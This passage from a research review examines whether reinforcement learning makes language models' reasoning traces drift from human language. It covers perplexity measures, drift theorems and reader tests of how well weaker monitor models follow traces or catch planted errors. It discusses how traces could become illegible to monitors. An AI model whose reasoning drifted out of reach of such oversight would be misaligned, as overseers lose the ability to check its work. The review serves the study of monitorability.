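Their reverse measurement, which scores the base model's traces under the policy, shows more directly that the policy moved away from the base model. These traces stay the same throughout training, so their entropy is constant, and a rise in their average surprisal under the policy must come from a growing divergence of the base model from the policy. The usual score improved in the same training runs, even though the two models moved further apart.

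Yue and colleagues found that lower entropy only partly explained the trained model's loss of variety. When they raised its temperature until its output had the same entropy as the base model's, it solved slightly more problems over many attempts, but still fewer than the base model.

A change of format may also have affected the perplexity curves. The Qwen2.5-Math models initially solved problems either with Python code or in ordinary prose, but they almost entirely stopped using code during training. The paper doesn't specify which of the three models its perplexity curves show. If they show a Qwen model, part of the fall in perplexity could come from the shift to prose, even if neither the code nor the prose became more predictable. Scoring only the prose traces at every checkpoint would separate the effect of this shift from any change in how predictable the prose is.

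The traces may also have become more natural. Yue and colleagues mention that base models given no worked examples often produce unformatted or nonsensical responses. Training that eliminated such responses would improve the writing and probably lower its perplexity. But replacing varied, human-like solutions with one stock solution would lower perplexity too. Someone would have to read a sample of traces from each checkpoint to tell which had happened.

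### Drift as a divergence from human language

Sullivan and Koller approached the question from the other side, starting with a definition of drift and then looking for the conditions that produce it. Let h be the distribution of human language for a task, covering both the trace z and the answer y. The drift of a policy is

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(h(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y\mid x)\big)\right]$$

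averaged over questions x. This is the opposite direction from the divergence inside a perplexity score, so it grows when the policy stops writing things that people write.

With this choice of direction, a loss of variety can increase drift far more than a large amount of gibberish. A policy that writes exactly like a person half the time and produces nonsense the other half still gives every human text at least half its original probability, so its drift is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats for an entire response. A policy that always writes the same excellent human proof has infinite drift, because it gives every other human text a probability of zero.

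### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller's first theorem is that outcome-based reinforcement learning allows unlimited drift. To prove it, they imagine a policy that always writes the trace people would be least likely to write, then gives the best answer. They mix this policy with the starting one. As the imagined policy's share grows, the expected reward never falls, but every ordinary trace becomes less probable. When that share reaches 99.9%, ordinary traces are 1,000 times less likely than at the start, which adds about 6.9 nats of drift.

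The proof shows only that the reward doesn't rule out such a policy. Real training moves in small steps from the starting model, and the theorem doesn't imply that those steps lead toward strange text. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this and cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

According to the second theorem, supervised fine-tuning can cause only a finite amount of drift. The policy learns to predict fixed example texts, and making those texts very improbable would increase its training loss. The paper assumes that every possible text has some probability in the training distribution, so the loss also keeps the policy from assigning zero probability to any human text.

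The limit may be far too loose to matter in practice. It depends on the largest ratio, over all possible texts, of a text's probability in human language to its probability in the training data. If some 1,000-token text is only 1% more likely per token in human language, its ratio is about 21,000. If it is twice as likely per token, the ratio has over 300 digits. A fine-tuned model could therefore drift a long way without exceeding the limit, especially if its training examples were machine-written shorthand.

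The third and strongest theorem is that for any limit a developer sets on drift, some policy beyond the limit earns more reward than the best policy within it. The policy with the highest possible reward always gives the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, to which this policy assigns zero probability, so its drift is infinite. Mixing a little of it into any other policy raises that policy's reward, so mixing it into the best policy within the limit must produce a policy outside the limit.

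### Plain English with infinite drift

The third theorem is correct, but it doesn't mean that a policy must write strangely to earn more reward. Take a problem that people solve correctly 90% of the time, and a policy that writes only human solutions. At first it writes correct and incorrect ones in the same proportions as people do. Training then makes the incorrect ones rarer, without changing a word of any solution:

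| Chance of an incorrect solution | KL(human ‖ policy), in nats | KL(policy ‖ human), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.01% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001% | 1.06 | 0.11 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.11 |

The drift in the middle column grows without limit, even though a person could have written every trace and every answer follows from its trace. The policy drifts here only because it makes fewer mistakes than people do. The divergence in the last column, which is the kind that contributes to perplexity, never exceeds 0.11 nats for the whole response.

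Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on a very hard task, people mostly write wrong solutions with wrong answers. A policy that kept writing human-like traces but gave right answers would have to follow wrong arguments with right answers, so the words in its traces would no longer mean what they used to.

The reply does not account for the few people who succeed. If one human attempt in a thousand is correct, a policy could learn to write only solutions like the correct one. KL(policy ‖ human) would then be log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is 0.007 nats per token over a 1,000-token response. Problems that no person has solved pose more difficulty for this argument, because there may be no human solutions to imitate. Even then, a policy can write a new argument in ordinary words, as mathematicians do when they prove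 something new.

Experiments are therefore needed to show whether readable wording lowers reward in practice. Sullivan and Koller haven't run any on this theorem yet, although they plan to. They cite one piece of evidence from DeepSeek, which trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. DeepSeek reported that the model had "poor readability and language mixing", with traces that switched between English and Chinese. Training against language mixing made the traces easier to read but lowered performance. This result covers one method on one model, and a different way of encouraging readable text might lower performance less.

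### Why they used readers instead of likelihood

Sullivan and Koller use three small instruction-tuned models as stand-ins for human language, reasoning that the three are unlikely to have drifted from it in the same way. They consider that measuring the full divergence between two language models would take too much computation, so they test whether the stand-ins can follow the policy's traces. They argue that the easier a trace is to follow, the less the policy has drifted.

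By their own definition, however, they could have used likelihood to compare drift between policies. A policy's drift equals the average surprisal of human solutions under that policy, minus the entropy of human solutions. Since the entropy is the same for every policy, whichever of two policies gives the same human solutions a higher average surprisal has drifted more. The dataset they used includes human-written solutions, and scoring them takes one forward pass each.

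This comparison would have its own bias. It would favor the fine-tuned models, which learned from solutions in the same style, even if the other policy wrote equally good English in a different style. Readers avoid this bias because they don't need the trace to match any particular wording.

A reader could in principle also notice when words have changed their meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a man adopts a dog and gets a 30% discount on grooming that costs $100. The policy wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", confusing the price of the grooming with the price of the dog. Perplexity would barely rise, because every word is common and the sentence is fluent. But the readers in this study might not notice the error either, because their task is to guess the policy's final answer, and the rest of the trace leads plainly to $70.

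### Thirty training runs on GSM8K

Sullivan and Koller trained three base models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They trained each model five times by reinforcement learning and five times by supervised fine-tuning, and kept the most accurate checkpoint from each run. Because one method often produced more accurate models than the other, they also compared checkpoints with similar accuracy.

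The readers saw between 0% and 90% of a trace, without the question, and guessed the final answer. A guess counted as successful if it matched the policy's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Leaving out the question stopped readers from solving the problem themselves.

For each model, the researchers plotted the readers' success against the share of the trace they had seen. The numbers below are the areas between the curves for the two training methods. A negative number means the readers followed the fine-tuned models' traces better.

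| Readers | Checkpoints | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three instruction-tuned models | Most accurate | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Three instruction-tuned models | Similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| The other four runs of the same kind | Most accurate | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| The other four runs of the same kind | Similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

Llama and Gemma traces were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, but for Qwen there was almost no difference. In the last two rows, the readers were models trained in the same way as the writer, from the same starting point. Llama models trained by reinforcement learning were worse at following one another's traces than fine-tuned Llama models were, and the same was true of Gemma. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run had drifted in a different direction. If so, a model trained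 on the same tasks as the writer might not be a reliable monitor of its traces.

Their explanation for Qwen's result is that GSM8K wasn't new to it. All three base models tended to answer a question and then invent further questions until they ran out of space. The reward depended on the last answer, so a model that could already solve the problem mainly had to learn to stop. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen's last answer was right in 20% of cases, and its first answer but not its last was right in another 41%, for a total of 61%. Its accuracy after reinforcement learning was 79%, so about two-thirds of the improvement could have come from learning to stop. The corresponding totals for Llama and Gemma were only 8% and 3%, but their accuracy rose to 23% and 12%, so these models must have learned something else as well.

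Sullivan and Koller hypothesise that drift is a by-product of learning new behaviour. While a model learns to solve an unfamiliar kind of problem, nothing stops its wording from changing too. The results fit this hypothesis, but they come from one dataset and three models, and the task was familiar only to Qwen. Qwen also differs from the other two models in size and pretraining data, and either difference could explain why its wording stayed natural.

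A trace's organisation can also affect the test. A trace that spends its first half restating the facts reveals less by the halfway point than one that starts calculating at once, even if both are clear. A terse trace that relies on the question may confuse a reader who hasn't seen the question, even if it would be clear to someone who has. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses a design closer to real monitoring, in which a verifier model predicts the answer from both the question and the reasoning.

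The sample traces in Sullivan and Koller's paper suggest that perplexity might have given the opposite result. After reinforcement learning, Llama began line after line with "The number of" or "The total number of". One of Gemma's traces contained "Chicken sausages are 38" twice in a row. Repetition like this usually lowers perplexity. The fine-tuned models' sentences were more varied, so a reference model might well have scored them as less natural. The researchers have released their code, so others could repeat the runs and check this.

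### Traces continued by weaker models

Roytburg and colleagues tested readers on a much larger scale, with 84,396 traces by 12 open reasoning models. The traces cover competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles from law school admission tests (LSAT). The researchers cut each trace at different points and gave the opening part to two weaker models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, which continued the reasoning and answered. The main score, transfer utility, is the weaker models' average accuracy across all the cut points. To keep the comparison fair, it covers only problems that all 12 models had solved.

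According to the abstract, traces from the best-performing models rank lowest, but the full table is more mixed. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, and ranked 11th of 12 for transfer utility. Apart from a smaller GPT-OSS model, the next most accurate were Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which ranked first and third. The overall correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39.

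Longer traces tended to score better, with a correlation of 0.68, which is unsurprising because they usually spell out more steps. But length doesn't fully explain the ranking, which still had a correlation of 0.73 with the original after the researchers adjusted for length. They also checked whether weaker models were only copying an answer that appeared early in the trace. Cutting traces off before the answer first appeared gave a similar ranking, with an average correlation of 0.84.

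There is evidence that this test predicts success at monitoring, but no such evidence for perplexity. The researchers asked weak models to judge whether traces were correct, including some in which another model had planted an error. In mathematics, monitors that flagged a trace as wrong were more often right if the trace came from a model with high transfer utility. The correlation was 0.90 for Phi-3-Mini on the planted errors, and 0.84 after adjusting for length. On the logic puzzles, transfer utility predicted how often a flag was right but not how many of the errors the monitor found. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length, probably because the monitors didn't know enough science to check the claims.

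The study compares finished models from different companies, so it can't show what reinforcement learning did to any of them. It also tests whether traces help weak models rather than people, who might find different traces helpful.

No published study appears to correlate perplexity with either kind of reader test, though results for GPT-OSS-20B suggest a link. Its clipped notes averaged 1.36 nats of surprisal in Yang, Lai and colleagues' comparison of teachers, about twice the figure for the best teacher, and it came ninth for transfer utility in a separate study. One model can't establish a correlation, but Roytburg and colleagues have published their 84,396 traces, so anyone with a reference model could score them all and test for one. The test should compare traces for the same problem and adjust for length, because longer traces often have both lower perplexity and higher transfer utility.

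### When perplexity should rise or fall

The earlier example with three responses also shows how a new task could raise perplexity. If only the response with a probability of 0.1 were correct, and training continued until the policy always wrote it, the average surprisal of the policy's responses under the base model would rise from 0.94 to 2.30 nats. The response could still be in plain English, and might be improbable because it uses an unusual method.

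Length penalties, which reduce the reward for long traces, should usually raise perplexity too, because leaving out easily predicted words raises the average surprisal per token even if total surprisal falls. The increase may be smaller in long traces, because abbreviations become more predictable as they are repeated.

| Effect of training | Likely change in perplexity under the base model | Change in wording |
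|---|---|---|
| Makes a common correct method more common | Falls | Possibly none |
| Finds a method that the base model rarely used | Rises | Possibly none |
| Leaves out predictable words to save space | Rises | More clipped |
| Settles on one sentence pattern | Falls | More monotonous |
| Removes nonsensical responses | Falls | More natural |

Several of these can happen in the same run, so the direction of the overall change in perplexity is weak evidence about the wording. A change between checkpoints is still a useful reason to look more closely, especially if the researcher also records entropy, trace length and the share of traces that contain code.

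This may be why the training studies seem to disagree. Yue and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues mostly used Qwen models on mathematics that the models could already partly do, so training could have lowered perplexity by making the models' existing habits more common. Sullivan and Koller found drift only in two models that could barely do the task before training, not in their Qwen model. Measuring both perplexity and legibility in those two models would be much more informative than another perplexity curve for Qwen.

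### Is drift the default?

Researchers disagree about whether wording drifts by default when developers reward only correct answers. Those who expect drift point out that such a reward does not constrain the wording, and that human languages also drift when groups of speakers lose contact. Their examples include strings written by OpenAI's o3, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and a GPT-5 trace, reproduced by Sullivan and Koller, that contains fragments such as "Ear illusions". Some of the odd words are far more common in o3's traces than in web text, and they appear when it answers science questions as well as in safety tests.

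Sceptics reply that the worst examples come from one company's models, which may have picked up strange wording by training on earlier models' traces. Most traces from open models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are close to ordinary English. Even R1-Zero, the usual example of unreadable reasoning, seems easier to read than o3. They suspect that strange wording comes from a poor starting point or a flaw in the training setup, and that better training would remove it with no loss of ability.

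They also argue that much of the apparent shorthand imitates human notes. In long traces, DeepSeek's V3.2 omits verbs and the spaces after commas. In puzzles about animals it shortens "Dog" to "Dg", which is unlikely to be part of an efficient code because it takes two tokens and the full word takes one. The occasional Chinese phrases in such traces sometimes contain the wrong character with the right pronunciation, a mistake that people make when typing Chinese on an English keyboard. Sullivan and Koller also note that bilingual people often switch languages mid-sentence, so it is unclear how far language mixing counts as drift.

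Those who argue that drift occurs accept that few models invent a new language. They claim that familiar words gradually take on new meanings, which is harder to notice and could matter more for monitoring. They also object to treating readable traces as evidence against drift, because companies may have trained their models to write readable ones. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on readable examples after its experience with R1-Zero. Anthropic has said that it trained directly on its models' reasoning before Claude 4.5, and that it began training later models on traces from earlier ones. Readable traces from these models therefore can't show what outcome rewards would do alone.

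That objection is sound, but it makes the claim about drift hard to test, since almost any model with readable traces could have had some undisclosed treatment. Such treatment also doesn't always make traces readable. OpenAI's safety training for o3 included fine-tuning on reasoning traces. The unusual vocabulary was there before this training, and samples from before and after it suggest that the repeated strings of odd words became more common.

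Current evidence indicates that reasoning traces can drift under outcome rewards, and the starting model and the novelty of the task probably affect how much. It is too early to say whether drift is the default. Finding out would take a long training run with public data and no reward or fine-tuning aimed at the wording, plus a second run that differs only in adding a reward aimed at the wording. Researchers could then score traces from both runs at regular intervals, using a reference model trained before machine-written reasoning became common, and have people read a sample.

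Laboratories could provide some of this evidence from runs they are already doing. None of their 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany new models, appears to include perplexity or any other likelihood-based measure of reasoning text. The closest is a count in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, for which the evaluation group Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5, and that these words often made sense in context. Such a count is easy to interpret, but it can't detect English words with new meanings. Adding a likelihood-based measure might take little extra work. Training systems that penalise divergence from a starting model already compute each token's probability under both that model and the policy, so developers who use them could publish the policy's entropy and its cross-entropy against the starting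 model for every checkpoint.
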